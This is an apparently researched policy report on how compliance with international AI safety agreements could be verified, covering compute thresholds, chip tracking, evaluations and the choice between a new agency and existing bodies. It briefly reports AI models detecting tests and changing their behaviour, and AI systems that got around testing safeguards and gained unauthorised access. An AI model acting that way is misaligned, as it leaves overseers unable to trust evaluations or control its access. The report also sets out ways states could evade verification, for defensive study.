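# Verifying international AI safety agreements: a new body or existing ones

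## What AI agreements would commit states to, and what a verifier would check

An international AI safety agreement is a set of promises between states about how they and the companies on their territory will build and release frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The promises might cap the computing power used to train a model, or require tests for dangerous abilities before its release. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that international proposals of this kind were still at a conceptual or early negotiating stage in April 2026. Some AI companies have also shown interest. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI's account of a May meeting of over 100 researchers and engineers, notes that OpenAI has raised the idea of a coordinated slowdown and that leaders at Anthropic and Google DeepMind have publicly called a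 collective slowdown preferable.

A state gains little from promises like these if it cannot tell whether its rivals keep them. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper that has not been peer reviewed, point out that a state which holds back alone may weaken its own AI industry and still face accidents and misuse from other countries' AI. They deliberately leave open which organisation should check compliance, but the choice between a new body and an existing one depends heavily on what the checks involve.

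### Verification, declarations and self-reporting

Verification means checking whether a party keeps an agreement, using evidence that does not depend on that party's word alone. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, defines it more widely as any process by which member states can assess each other's compliance. The report distinguishes unilateral methods, such as satellite images and espionage, from cooperative ones, in which the inspected state helps to demonstrate its own compliance. Researchers call the inspected party the Prover and the inspecting party the Verifier. In a treaty between two powers, each would have both roles.

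A declaration is a formal statement of what a party holds or does, such as its chips, data centres or training runs. A declaration that nobody checks is self-reporting, and AI law has so far gone no further than that. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A US executive order of October 2023 required developers to report large training runs, until another order revoked it in January 2025. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models before release by agreement with their developers. Ansari found that all three rely on developers' own compute figures and have no independent technical means of checking them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, warns that self-reporting cannot replace external oversight.

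A verifier would check a state's declaration for correctness (what the state declared is true) and completeness (it declared everything it should have), terms that AI researchers borrow from nuclear inspectors. Completeness is much harder to establish. A verifier can visit a declared data centre and count what is there, but visits to declared sites cannot prove that there are no undeclared ones.

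A dedicated verifier is a body that states create mainly to check compliance with one agreement. An existing body is one that existed before the agreement and takes on the checking, or perhaps only collecting reports, as a new task. Several proposals call for an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Neither kind of body has to punish violators. The IAEA mainly refers apparent violations to the UN Security Council, and Baker and colleagues assume a similar division of labour for AI.

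### Compute commitments and evaluation commitments

Compute is the processing power used to train or run AI, measured in chips or arithmetic operations (FLOP). Under a compute commitment, a state would declare its AI chips and the data centres that house them, and would keep every training run on its territory below an agreed number of operations. An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. Under an evaluation commitment, developers would test each frontier model for risks such as its usefulness to someone building a biological weapon. They would then act on the results, for example by adding safeguards and testing again, or by halting further development and large-scale release while the risk remains unmanageable.

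States want to avoid catastrophe, and compute limits and test scores are proxies for that goal. Baker and colleagues stress that a rule such as "trained with fewer than X operations" or "scores Y on this test" may miss the danger it was meant to address. A verifier could confirm that a state fully complies with a rule even if the rule is badly chosen.

Harack and colleagues graded sample agreements by how well states could verify them today and after five years of serious effort. They judged that states could already verify agreements to pool resources in a joint institution. They said the same of agreements to share chips or knowledge of AI risks, provided the giver can accept the chance of misuse. Rules about what data centres compute, a category that includes both compute and evaluation commitments, went from "no" today to "yes" after five years. Rules on AI-enabled weapons moved only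 from very limited to limited. The grades are expert judgements based on deliberately pessimistic assumptions: developers can scatter training over many small sites at little cost, algorithms improve fast, and treaties must cover even secret military uses.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are more hopeful about the short term. They think verification of many agreements is likely feasible even if states need it very soon, because physical access can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet. If that is right, much of the disagreement about feasibility is about how much intrusion states would accept, since without that technology they would have to let foreign inspectors into their facilities.

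### What a compute threshold implies

The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists several practical reasons for negotiators to count compute: frontier training needs enormous amounts of it, the chips sit in large facilities that others can detect, nobody can copy a chip the way they can copy data or an algorithm, and one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced chips.

A compute threshold is an amount of compute above which an agreement's duties apply. What it means on the ground depends on simple arithmetic. Suppose that a chip can perform 10^15 operations per second, a round figure close to the rated speed of Nvidia's H100, and that a training run achieves 40% of that in practice. Each chip then contributes 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, and

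time to reach the threshold = threshold ÷ (number of chips × 4 × 10^14).

Sixteen chips deliver 6.4 × 10^15 operations per second, so they need about 1.6 × 10^8 seconds, or five years, to perform 10^24 operations. A cluster of 100,000 chips delivers 4 × 10^19 operations per second and performs 10^26 operations in 2.5 × 10^6 seconds, about a month. The same division gives the other entries here.

| Chips | Time to 10^24 | Time to 10^25 | Time to 10^26 |
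|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 50 years | 500 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 10 months | 8 years |
| 5,000 | 6 days | 2 months | 19 months |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |

With a ceiling of 10^26, a verifier can ignore the room with sixteen chips, and even a hidden site with 1,000 chips is little concern because its owner would need eight years to reach the ceiling. If the ceiling were 10^24, the owner could exceed it in a month. A verifier could lose track of 1,000 chips because they are such a small share of production. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024, so 1,000 chips would be less than 0.1% of one year's shipments of a single model.

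The table also shows why a verifier cannot look only for giant sites. Twenty data centres with 5,000 chips each can match one with 100,000 if the developer can make them work together. Scher and Thiergart expect a cheat to do this, and conclude that inspectors may have to monitor even relatively small facilities. Ansari reports that startups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds, though nobody knows whether such methods can keep up with frontier training. A developer could also disguise a large run in its records. For example, it could record a run of 5.8 × 10^23 operations, the size of the one that produced the language model BLOOM, as 58 separate runs of 10^22.

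Thresholds also become outdated as chips get faster and algorithms need less compute for the same result. A fixed number of operations produces a more capable model each year. Developers can get around a training threshold without hiding any chips. Ansari cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on developers who fine-tune an existing model, transfer the abilities of a large unreleased model into a smaller one, or use the extra compute when the model answers questions instead of when it trains. Baker and colleagues accept that no threshold can hold indefinitely. They see verification as a way to oversee the frontier for long enough that societies can prepare defences before the same abilities become cheap.

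### Checking compute, from the declaration to the workload

Take a state that declares one data centre with 100,000 chips and reports that it spent the year serving customers and trained nothing above 10^26 operations. In the framework of Baker and colleagues, which adapts one from the IAEA, the verifier has to establish four things:

- the state has no other large cluster, at another site or behind a wall in the declared one;
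- the declared cluster did no large piece of work beyond what the state declared;
- the declared work is what the chips really did;
- that work obeys the agreement's rules.

A rational state that wanted to cheat would exploit whichever of these the verifier checks worst, so the chance of catching a violation is roughly the chance of catching it there. For example, a verifier that counts chips accurately can still miss a violation if it doesn't know what the chips are being used for.

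Inspectors would begin at the declared building. Scher and Thiergart describe inspectors counting the chips and setting up cameras there, mainly to make sure that declared chips do not leave. Of the six verification mechanisms in Ansari's taxonomy, only on-site inspection is rated "currently deployable", although it takes a lot of labour and cannot by itself provide continuous monitoring. Inspectors could also visit during construction and compare the building with its plans, as the IAEA does at nuclear facilities to rule out hidden rooms.

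Chips might eventually report their own location by responding to timed signals from several dozen servers around the world. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick response shows that the chip is near the server that sent the signal. Ansari reports that Brass and Aarne think software for this could run on chips soon, at a cost below $1 million over several years. The weak point is the secret key with which the chip signs its responses, because anyone who extracts the key can respond from somewhere else.

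Satellites and thermal images can help find a hidden second cluster, but a determined state could build one underground or under water. Baker and colleagues class these methods as supplements that a cheating state could evade. Like Scher and Thiergart, they put more weight on tracking chips. A verifier would confirm the location and owner of a random sample of chips, from manufacture to destruction, which is practical because few factories make them. Chips bought before the agreement leave a gap, because inspectors would have to trace them retroactively and would probably fail to find some.

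A verifier would also need to check how the chips are used. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which produced the Oxford report, observes that an inspector in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about its computations without special tools. The main method for checking use is compute accounting. The operator keeps a register of every large job, the verifier confirms the entries, and the two compare the total computation recorded with what the chips could have performed.

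A run of 10^26 operations would occupy the 100,000-chip site for 29 days, about 8% of its year, so the accounts need an error much smaller than 8% to rule one out. The margin falls to 0.8% for a country with a million chips, and to 0.08% for the single site if the ceiling is 10^24 operations. Measurements from outside the chips are imprecise, and Baker and colleagues recommend them only where the parties can tolerate a small share of unexplained use, which in practice means high thresholds.

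To confirm the entries, a verifier could re-run random segments of a declared job on a "trusted cluster", a small set of computers that both sides have secured, and check whether the results roughly match. A cheat may forge records of work that never took place, so the method needs further tests against this. The same model with the same input also does not always produce exactly the same output on AI chips, which complicates the comparison. At the May 2026 workshop, a Harvard researcher presented a prototype that handles this variation.

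Cruder methods classify a workload by its power draw or network traffic, without inspecting the computation itself. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, in data centres whose operators were not trying to fool them. Nobody has systematically tested the classifiers on operators who were. Scher and Thiergart instead favour a physical limit on bandwidth. Groups of, say, 128 chips could exchange data freely with each other but would have only a slow connection to the outside, so they could answer users' questions but not join a large training run. They thought this would need only minor changes to existing equipment. Ansari is more doubtful about limits on the chips themselves, rating them speculative and citing newer research in which large-scale training worked with a hundredth of the usual bandwidth between chips. That research weakens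 the case for relying on such limits.

### Six layers, and how ready they are

Baker and colleagues group the possible verification methods into six layers. Ideally, each layer would cover all four tasks by itself, so a state trying to cheat would have to evade several layers at once.

One layer of verification would rely on two features that some AI chips already have: secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved system software, and confidential computing, which isolates a computation even from the machine's owner. Together they could produce signed records of everything a chip ran. This layer could reveal the most, but it also has the worst security problems. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities for 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of such technology, and flaws in the silicon usually cannot be repaired. Replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

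Two layers use separate devices that engineers could attach to existing machines. Network taps would copy a random sample of the data that passes between chips, and analog sensors would record physical traces such as power draw. If a job takes longer or draws more power than its description explains, that suggests something else is running. Both sides would have to vet every device, because a sensor could also be used to spy. To keep error margins narrow, the parties might need one sensor per chip, or millions in total, and the most thorough taps would require a redesign of proprietary networking hardware.

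The remaining three layers depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. Developing frontier AI takes many people. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google 1,254 to Gemini, without counting everyone who builds and maintains the data centres. A treaty could let employees see what their employer declared and meet inspectors regularly in private. This approach needs no new technology and would also expose attempts to tamper with the instruments, since tampering requires people. Its reliability is unknown. A state could restrict the forbidden work to a small, closely watched team, and AI systems that write their own code will make such teams smaller.

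Baker and colleagues sketched a plausible defence against every way of cheating they identified. Those sketches still have to become devices that withstand attack, and the field that would build them is young. Cankaya, in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, counted about 40 people at what was billed as the first workshop on AI treaty verification, early in 2026. *AViD Workshop 2026* reported that by the May meeting, proving which version of a model is running looked technically tractable. However, confidential computing was typically unsuitable for practical large-scale training or use of the biggest models. Cryptographic proofs that reveal nothing about the model had historically taken many orders of magnitude more computation than the work they certify, though the gap was closing. Many of the approaches were not ready to deploy at scale.

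Estimates of how long verification mechanisms will take to be ready differ widely. Ansari concludes that the mechanisms a treaty most needs are the least mature, and quotes 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip metering and another 4 years before enough chips carry it, or five and a half to eight years in total. Harack and colleagues estimate a few years of serious effort. Their estimate is shorter largely because one scheme they describe adds devices to data centres and builds a single mutually verified facility, so it doesn't have to wait for a new generation of chips. The UN Scientific Advisory Board consulted experts whose estimates ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility. Governments that wanted an agreement in force next year would have to base it on declarations, inspectors, interviews and intelligence, and include a provision for adding technical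 instruments later.

### Why evaluations are harder to check than chips

The result of an AI evaluation depends on the evaluator's skill, whereas any competent inspector would get the same chip count. If a test team fails to get dangerous help out of a model, the model may lack the ability or the team may lack the skill, and the published score would be the same either way. A verifier therefore needs staff about as good as the developer's own. Outside evaluators do not meet that standard today. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes them as short of resources and able to see little of how developers build their models. MIRI's *Summary* of the Scher and Thiergart survey adds that, as of 2026, AI capabilities still outpace evaluators' ability to test them. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, campaigns against building more powerful AI under present conditions, so it has a stake in this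 claim, but many people who do not share its conclusions also complain about weak tests.

The verifier also needs access to the model itself, which is difficult to arrange because the model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) are the developer's most valuable secret. Baker and colleagues explain why testing the public product is not enough. Such tests reveal nothing about models that a state or company uses only internally, a dishonest developer might recognise the tester and serve a safer model, and behaviour alone does not show how a model was trained. The verifier, in turn, needs to keep its test questions secret, because a developer who sees them can prepare the model for them and some questions about weapons may be classified.

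Confidential computing is one way to check sensitive material without revealing it. Both parties approve a program in advance, each feeds in encrypted material, and only the result comes out, possibly just a pass or a fail. The UK AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy tools. But Baker and colleagues expect that determined attackers could break the current versions. The pilot is therefore better evidence that the method could work between friendly parties than that it could support a treaty between rivals.

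Even if a model passes its evaluation, the verifier has to check that it is, and remains, the model in use. Developers can alter a finished model by fine-tuning, which typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in the original training. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, that is less than 10^24 operations, or under a month on 1,000 chips. A regime built to catch training runs of 10^26 operations would not be designed to detect such a small run, so an evaluation commitment requires closer monitoring of compute than a cap on training does. Anthropic has publicly committed to a prototype of "provable inference", which would sign a model's outputs to tie them to a particular set of weights, so that an auditor could detect whether a different model had been substituted.

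Verification can be difficult even when a state cooperates fully. Rost (2026) argues in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that disclosure works when a company is keeping secrets, but becomes less effective when the model detects the test and adjusts its behaviour. Access to the weights and training logs does not resolve this problem. Rost was the only rater of the six governance arrangements in the paper and offers the pattern as a hypothesis. If it holds, a state could make honest declarations, give inspectors full access, and still certify a model that is more dangerous than its test scores indicate, without anyone breaking the agreement.

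Finally, the verifier has to check that the developer acted on the result. If the agreement requires a filter on questions about pathogens, the verifier has to confirm that the filter runs on every copy of the model. Scher and Thiergart call this kind of monitoring difficult, and think the most promising approach is security strong enough to keep the model's weights inside a few closely watched data centres.

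### What any verifier needs

A verifier would need three kinds of specialist. Hardware engineers would count chips and spot tampered ones. Building and attacking the instruments would require computer-security researchers, whose experience Baker and colleagues consider the most useful for developing verification technology. Evaluations would require machine-learning researchers, whom AI companies also want to hire. If an agreement only capped compute, the verifier could manage without machine-learning researchers for a while.

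The verifier needs the right to enter declared sites and suspicious undeclared ones. It also needs chipmakers' sales and shipping records, private conversations with employees, and controlled use of the models. A body that is only allowed to receive reports can compare them with each other and with public information. This occasionally exposes a false statement but cannot show that the reports are complete.

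Confidentiality limits what a verifier can check. States fear that showing more will expose their secrets, a tension that Harack and colleagues call the transparency-security tradeoff and regard as the central political challenge for some agreements. A list of data centres is less sensitive than the code and weights inside them, so the two need different handling. One precedent from nuclear practice is for the host to accompany inspectors at every step. For the trusted cluster, Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier supply and operate the machines while the inspected state controls everything that leaves the room. Human auditors who design each test based on the last one can find more than a fixed program would, but they also learn more that they could later disclose, so states will have to decide how much confidentiality to risk for a more thorough check.

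A verifier also needs a procedure for inconclusive results, because instruments fail and registers contain honest mistakes. Baker and colleagues suggest escalating steps, starting with a request for clarification, followed by a focused investigation, more intrusive checks, and finally a temporary pause of the cluster or partial penalties. States may more easily trust a third party than a rival to handle such cases in good faith. However, a third party may take longer to set up, and it has no spies, so it depends on what national intelligence agencies choose to share.

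### Five measures of a compliance record

No one has run such a regime for AI, but states have run comparable ones for nuclear material, chemical weapons, aircraft safety, money laundering and much else, some with a purpose-built inspectorate and some without. Their records are the best evidence on who should verify AI agreements, provided we ask the same questions of each regime. Rost does this for AI governance using a political science method called structured, focused comparison. The method's limits also apply here. A handful of cases can suggest patterns but cannot isolate causes, since a well-designed regime may owe its success to an easy problem. In this report, a regime's compliance record consists of five measures.

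Participation is the share of parties that report at all, and that report on time. It comes first because a state outside the agreement can host a data centre that the agreement forbids. But high participation in a reporting system can be easy to achieve if nobody checks the reports.

Access is what the verifier may see in practice: which sites it can visit, how much notice it must give, which instruments it can use, and whether the host can refuse. The treaty text is only a starting point for assessing access, because an inspection right that no one has ever used is weaker than the text suggests.

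Detection covers which violations came to light and who found them. Who found them matters just as much because, as Baker and colleagues note, the IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies rather than through its own work. A regime that relies on tips should not get full credit for the discoveries. A record with no violations is ambiguous, since it could mean that every state complied or that inspectors missed the violations.

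Consequences are what happened to a violator once others knew of the violation: an explanation, a correction, a public finding, sanctions, or nothing. Verification and enforcement are separate, but a state has less reason to fear a finding if earlier ones led to no action.

Cost covers the budget and staff, while speed covers both the years between the decision to verify and the first real inspection and the time from suspicion to finding. Speed may matter more for AI than it did elsewhere. By the arithmetic above, a cluster of 100,000 chips completes a forbidden run of 10^26 operations in 29 days, and many international bodies give governments longer than that to reply to a letter.

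## The case for a new AI verifier and the case for using existing bodies

On 21 September 2026 Finland's president published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, a one-page statement he had launched with Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre. The signatories want companies to test models before deployment and give qualified outsiders enough access to assess the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "build on existing international mechanisms and explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds.

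The request to UN members leaves open who should check an AI agreement, because it endorses both existing bodies and a possible new one. The phrase "enable verification" is also vague, since it would fit either a body that only wrote inspection standards for national authorities or one with its own inspectors. Støre may want the latter, since he compared the institution to the IAEA, according to *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (Anews, 2026). *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (Hindustan Times, 2026) notes that the statement is not binding, creates no agency and specifies no thresholds.

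### Who has called for what

Twenty-two leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the European Commission signed at the launch, including the heads of government of Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore and the presidents of Kenya and South Africa. By November, 32 states and the Commission had signed, according to figures from Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, in Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*.

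The missing countries matter more than the total. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) listed the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India as missing the day after the launch. Without the United States and China, an institution would have little frontier development to inspect. Britain and France have their own plans. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's G20 presidency. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, gathered signatures in November for a separate appeal, which the Prime Minister of Canada published as *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). According to dpa-AFX, Macron said 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders backed the appeal, and argued that companies should have to accept its principles to gain access to markets.

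Companies had raised the idea of an international body earlier. In June 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for an organisation that would let the world act together, "including slowing frontier development when needed". A week before, Anthropic had written that slowing AI development would likely be good if it were possible. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* presents these as a shared demand, though the Anthropic passage it quotes is about pace and does not mention an organisation. Both companies expected to list their shares that year, and a common limit would also bind their competitors, so the calls could reflect self-interest as well as real concern.

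The UN's own proposal is more modest. At a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November, Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, "backed by independent and credible oversight" (Arab News, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*). Advanced models would undergo independent checks, and countries would report serious incidents across borders. The Berliner Zeitung, in *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*, called the summit's closing declaration a political appeal without firm financial pledges and found no sign of a commitment from Washington or Beijing.

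Before the summit, Gill had described the framework as a structure on which countries could build their own safety systems, not a treaty or a regulation. In an interview with Goldberg, published as *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*, he said that cooperation should make national approaches more compatible "without imposing a single model". If negotiators keep to that aim, "independent oversight" could mean national evaluators who follow similar methods. That would help the many countries that have no such evaluators, but it would not let one state check whether another was keeping a promise.

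### A coalition that limits training

The most detailed plan for a new verifier is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI published in November 2025. Superintelligence here means AI that far exceeds human ability across intellectual work. The United States and China would lead a coalition that other states could join, and a new Coalition Technical Body would verify compliance. A director-general would run the body's technical staff under an executive council of member states.

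The draft prohibits training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the threshold at which the EU's AI Act imposes extra duties. It also prohibits more than 10^23 operations of further training on an existing model. Developers could carry out runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations if they declared them and accepted monitoring. The technical body could revise these limits as algorithms improve.

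Members would have to move any cluster more powerful than sixteen H100 chips into a declared facility, where the body would monitor it. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach the main ceiling, but only about six months to pass the 10^23 limit on further training. The draft therefore tolerates some small violations to avoid registering every computer with a good graphics card.

The body would monitor chip factories so that it could register new chips when they were made, and it would verify what the chips in declared facilities were computing. Members would ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify, such as work on much more efficient training. The body would look for hidden activity by combining tips from whistleblowers with members' intelligence, and it could carry out challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspicious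 sites.

Member states would remain responsible for enforcement. The draft permits "protective actions" against a state that endangers the agreement's purpose, up to and including cyber sabotage and military attacks on AI hardware. A false accusation from the verifier would therefore be very damaging. The plan also depends on its authors' view of the danger, because a government that thinks superintelligence is unlikely, or safe, has little reason to accept limits this strict. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues concede that the political will does not yet exist.

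### An agency that certifies governments

Haydn Belfield (2025) proposes an International AI Agency that would leave most inspections to national regulators. Each country would pass its own rules for frontier AI, requiring developers to assess risks, get approval before large training runs, report how they use their data centres and pass a further check before release. The agency would help harmonise these rules and would certify countries that met the standard. Trager and colleagues have proposed certifying states in a similar way, modelled on civil aviation.

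A companion treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, would bar countries without a certified regime from importing advanced AI chips, which would pressure them to get certified. Belfield compares the agency with the IAEA and the chip agreement with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons. The certification standard would be the most important threshold for a government, because failing to meet it would cut off the country's supply of chips. National law would set the compute thresholds.

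This agency could be smaller than MIRI's technical body. It would audit regulators, and most company secrets would never leave the country. But its audits could miss cheating by the government itself. A military laboratory could secretly train a model while the regulator licensed every company properly, and the auditors would find nothing wrong. MIRI's plan has a better chance of catching this because its inspectors would track the chips directly.

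The import ban would also affect countries unevenly. A country in Europe or the Gulf that wants to build large data centres depends on foreign chips and would lose a great deal. The United States is home to the leading chip designers and is unlikely to cut off its own supply. China already faces American export controls and is building its own chip industry. The ban would therefore put the least pressure on the two countries whose compliance matters most, although it could stop developers from moving to a country with weaker rules.

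### The case for existing bodies

The UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts that Guterres convened in 2023, considered an international AI agency but did not recommend founding one at that stage. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), found that many countries had no part in the main AI initiatives, that those initiatives overlapped, and that promises often led to no action. An inspectorate would not have solved most of these problems, and the group proposed lighter arrangements, including a scientific panel, a policy dialogue and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat.

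The advisory body's 2024 report said that states might need a stronger institution with powers to monitor, verify and enforce if AI risks became more serious and more concentrated. The signatories of the Call for Control think the risks have grown, citing AI systems that got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. The report is therefore weak evidence against creating an agency now, even for someone who agrees with all of it.

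Another reason for caution is that the International Atomic Energy Agency, the body people most often want to copy, may be a poor model for AI. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman, who has himself proposed an international AI agency, points out that nuclear weapons require particular materials and are expensive to build and hard to hide, while AI has countless uses and harmful versions may be inexpensive and easy to hide. The comparison works badly for a small model that someone has adapted to do harm, but better for frontier training, which still needs large numbers of specialised chips.

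Using existing bodies would mean splitting the work among institutions that already do something similar. The IAEA seals equipment, installs cameras and checks operators' accounts against inspectors' counts. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 states coordinate export controls on sensitive technology, maintains control lists that cover electronics. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, develops technical standards with governments and companies. National institutes such as Britain's AI Security Institute test models. The UN Secretariat could keep the register of declarations.

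Each of these bodies would need substantial changes. The IAEA has no team of machine-learning researchers. Wassenaar has no inspectors, takes decisions by consensus, and includes Russia but not China. The telecommunication union has no right to enter a data centre, and the British institute works with developers by agreement. Joining all of these arrangements would not commit a state to letting foreign inspectors examine its chips. Using an existing body can save the time needed to build laboratories, hire administrators and write procedures, but states would have to negotiate inspection rights either way.

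Governments could also attach AI rules to an existing treaty. They might add a protocol to an arms-control agreement, or extend export-control lists so that chip sellers have to report who receives their products. This works best where the new rule resembles the old one. A chip register would fit within export controls, for example, but no existing treaty is an obvious place for a duty to test models for deception.

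### How an agreement can borrow a body

The simplest legal route is for the parties to name an organisation in their treaty to check compliance. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does this by requiring states without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards. The treaty creates the duty to admit inspectors, so the organisation does not need power over states that have not joined. The organisation's governing board still has to accept the task and find the money for it.

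The organisation's founding document must also allow the work. In 1996, the International Court of Justice declined to answer the World Health Organization's question about whether using nuclear weapons would be lawful, because the question fell outside the organisation's functions, even though such weapons plainly damage health. The ruling concerned a request for legal advice, not an inspection task, but it rests on the general principle that an international organisation has the powers its members gave it. The IAEA's statute is about atomic energy, so inspecting chips that have no connection to nuclear power would be hard to fit into it.

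In that case the members would have to amend the statute, which is slow. An amendment to the IAEA statute needs a two-thirds vote at the General Conference and then acceptance by two-thirds of all members. In 1999 the conference approved an amendment to enlarge the agency's board, but 25 years later too few members had accepted it for it to take effect. If an AI agreement depended on a similar amendment, states with no interest in AI could delay it for years without opposing it.

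A UN resolution is faster. The General Assembly can set up a committee, ask the Secretariat to collect declarations or request a study by majority vote. But its resolutions on such matters are recommendations, so they cannot force a government to let inspectors into a building. The Security Council can impose binding duties, as it did after the Gulf War in 1991, when it ordered Iraq to accept inspections by a new UN commission. Any of the five permanent members can veto such an order. They include the United States and China, the leading AI powers, so the Council could impose inspections on a third country but not on either of those two against its will.

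These routes can be combined. States could sign a short treaty that commits them to declare their chips and accept inspections. They could name an existing organisation as the temporary secretariat, and a resolution could authorise UN staff to help. After a few years, they could decide whether the work needed its own agency. States would avoid waiting for a complete new institution or an amended statute, but only if the treaty contained the inspection rights from the start.

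### Speed, skill and money

Advocates of existing bodies usually say that these bodies could start sooner. They already have offices, staff and legal status, whereas a new agency has to wait for a treaty to enter into force. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests has never done so, because it requires ratification by 44 named states and several have refused. But in 1996 its signatories also created a preparatory commission, which has built a worldwide network of sensors and detected North Korea's nuclear tests. The commission cannot carry out the treaty's on-site inspections until the treaty takes effect. A new AI verifier could likewise begin provisionally, using satellite images and voluntary declarations, but it would lack the access that matters most for checking what chips do.

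Some critics think both options take too long. Matthias Spielkamp, who heads the Berlin civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, objected to the Call for Control because a global agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he argues that the EU and the US government could act now by enforcing existing laws on AI and hacking and by making developers liable. This is a good argument for not waiting, but verification would still be needed, because a Chinese official cannot confirm that American regulators are enforcing American law, and American officials have the same problem with China.

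The need for technical experts favours a new body. AI companies pay machine-learning researchers far more than public institutions do, and agencies in the UN's common system, including the IAEA, follow a shared salary scale. States could let a new agency set its own pay and hire mainly researchers and engineers. But founding an agency would not increase the number of experts, and it might draw them away from national institutes that already test models. Those institutes could lend staff instead, which would be quicker but would leave inspectors dependent on their home governments.

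Any body that relies on the UN budget has a funding problem. Members owed a record $1.57 billion in regular dues at the end of 2025, according to the United Nations' *Fifth Committee (Administrative and Budgetary) Approves Five Texts* (2026), and Guterres warned that the organisation could run out of cash by July. The debt equals almost half of the $3.45 billion budget for 2026. When the General Assembly adopted that budget, the United Nations reported that it largely followed a proposal to cut resources by 15% and staff by nearly 19%. UN rules make the shortage worse because the organisation must credit unspent money to members, even when it went unspent only because they paid late.

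A separate agency would avoid the UN's cash crisis but could run short of money itself. If the United States and China provided most of its budget, either could weaken inspections by paying late. States could reduce this risk with a levy on advanced chips or large data centres, so that the agency's income grew with the amount of equipment it had to check. Governments would still have to collect the levy. Voluntary funding looks less reliable. Guterres has proposed a fund of about $3 billion to help countries build AI capacity, but the Bridgetown declaration named no donors for it.

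### Membership, vetoes and secrets

A small club can agree on strict rules more easily than the UN's 193 members can. It could also start with the few countries where frontier developers and chip suppliers are concentrated. MIRI's coalition is open to all states but depends on its two leaders. A developer could escape a club's rules by moving to a country outside it. Belfield's import ban is one way to address this, as long as the chip-making countries are members and can stop smuggling.

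Countries outside the club would also object to rules made without them. Gill stresses that harm can arise wherever people deploy AI without safeguards. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, complained at Bridgetown that small states often have no say in rules that affect them. Universal membership gives these countries a voice and makes them more likely to report incidents and hidden data centres. But they don't all need a vote on how inspectors examine a server in Texas or Guizhou. An agreement could admit every state and give operational decisions to a smaller council, as the IAEA does with its Board of Governors.

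Vetoes are a common objection to using the UN, and the Security Council could not punish a permanent member that voted to protect itself. A new agency could reach its findings by majority vote, so that no accused state could suppress them. Existing bodies outside the Council could do the same, including the IAEA, whose board has no vetoes. The voting rule therefore matters more here than whether the body is new. Under either option, a majority could publish a finding against the United States or China but could hardly compel either to shut down a data centre. The likely penalty would be that the other side stopped complying too.

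It is harder to say whether a new or existing body would better protect secrets. An established agency has confidentiality rules and experience applying them, while a new one would have to earn trust during its first inspections. But an agency's record can also include failures. The UN commission that inspected Iraq in the 1990s relied heavily on experts lent by governments, and its reputation suffered after press reports in 1999 that American intelligence had used its work to spy on the country. Its successor put its inspectors on the UN payroll. An AI verifier's staff would face a stronger temptation to misuse their access, since stolen model weights could be worth billions of dollars to a government or company. Rules on staff loyalty would help, but they would not replace technical protections such as confidential computing.

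### One institution or many

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) used the history of other international regimes to examine this choice for AI governance as a whole. They found that a central institution can have more political influence than separate bodies and can save governments the cost of attending many overlapping meetings. Those costs fall hardest on small states, which cannot send specialists to every forum.

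Centralisation also has two serious risks in their account. A central body may be too slow and brittle to adapt when the technology changes. It also has to trade breadth against depth, because strict rules deter countries from joining, while rules that everyone accepts may be too weak to matter. An AI verifier is especially exposed to the first risk because compute thresholds go out of date.

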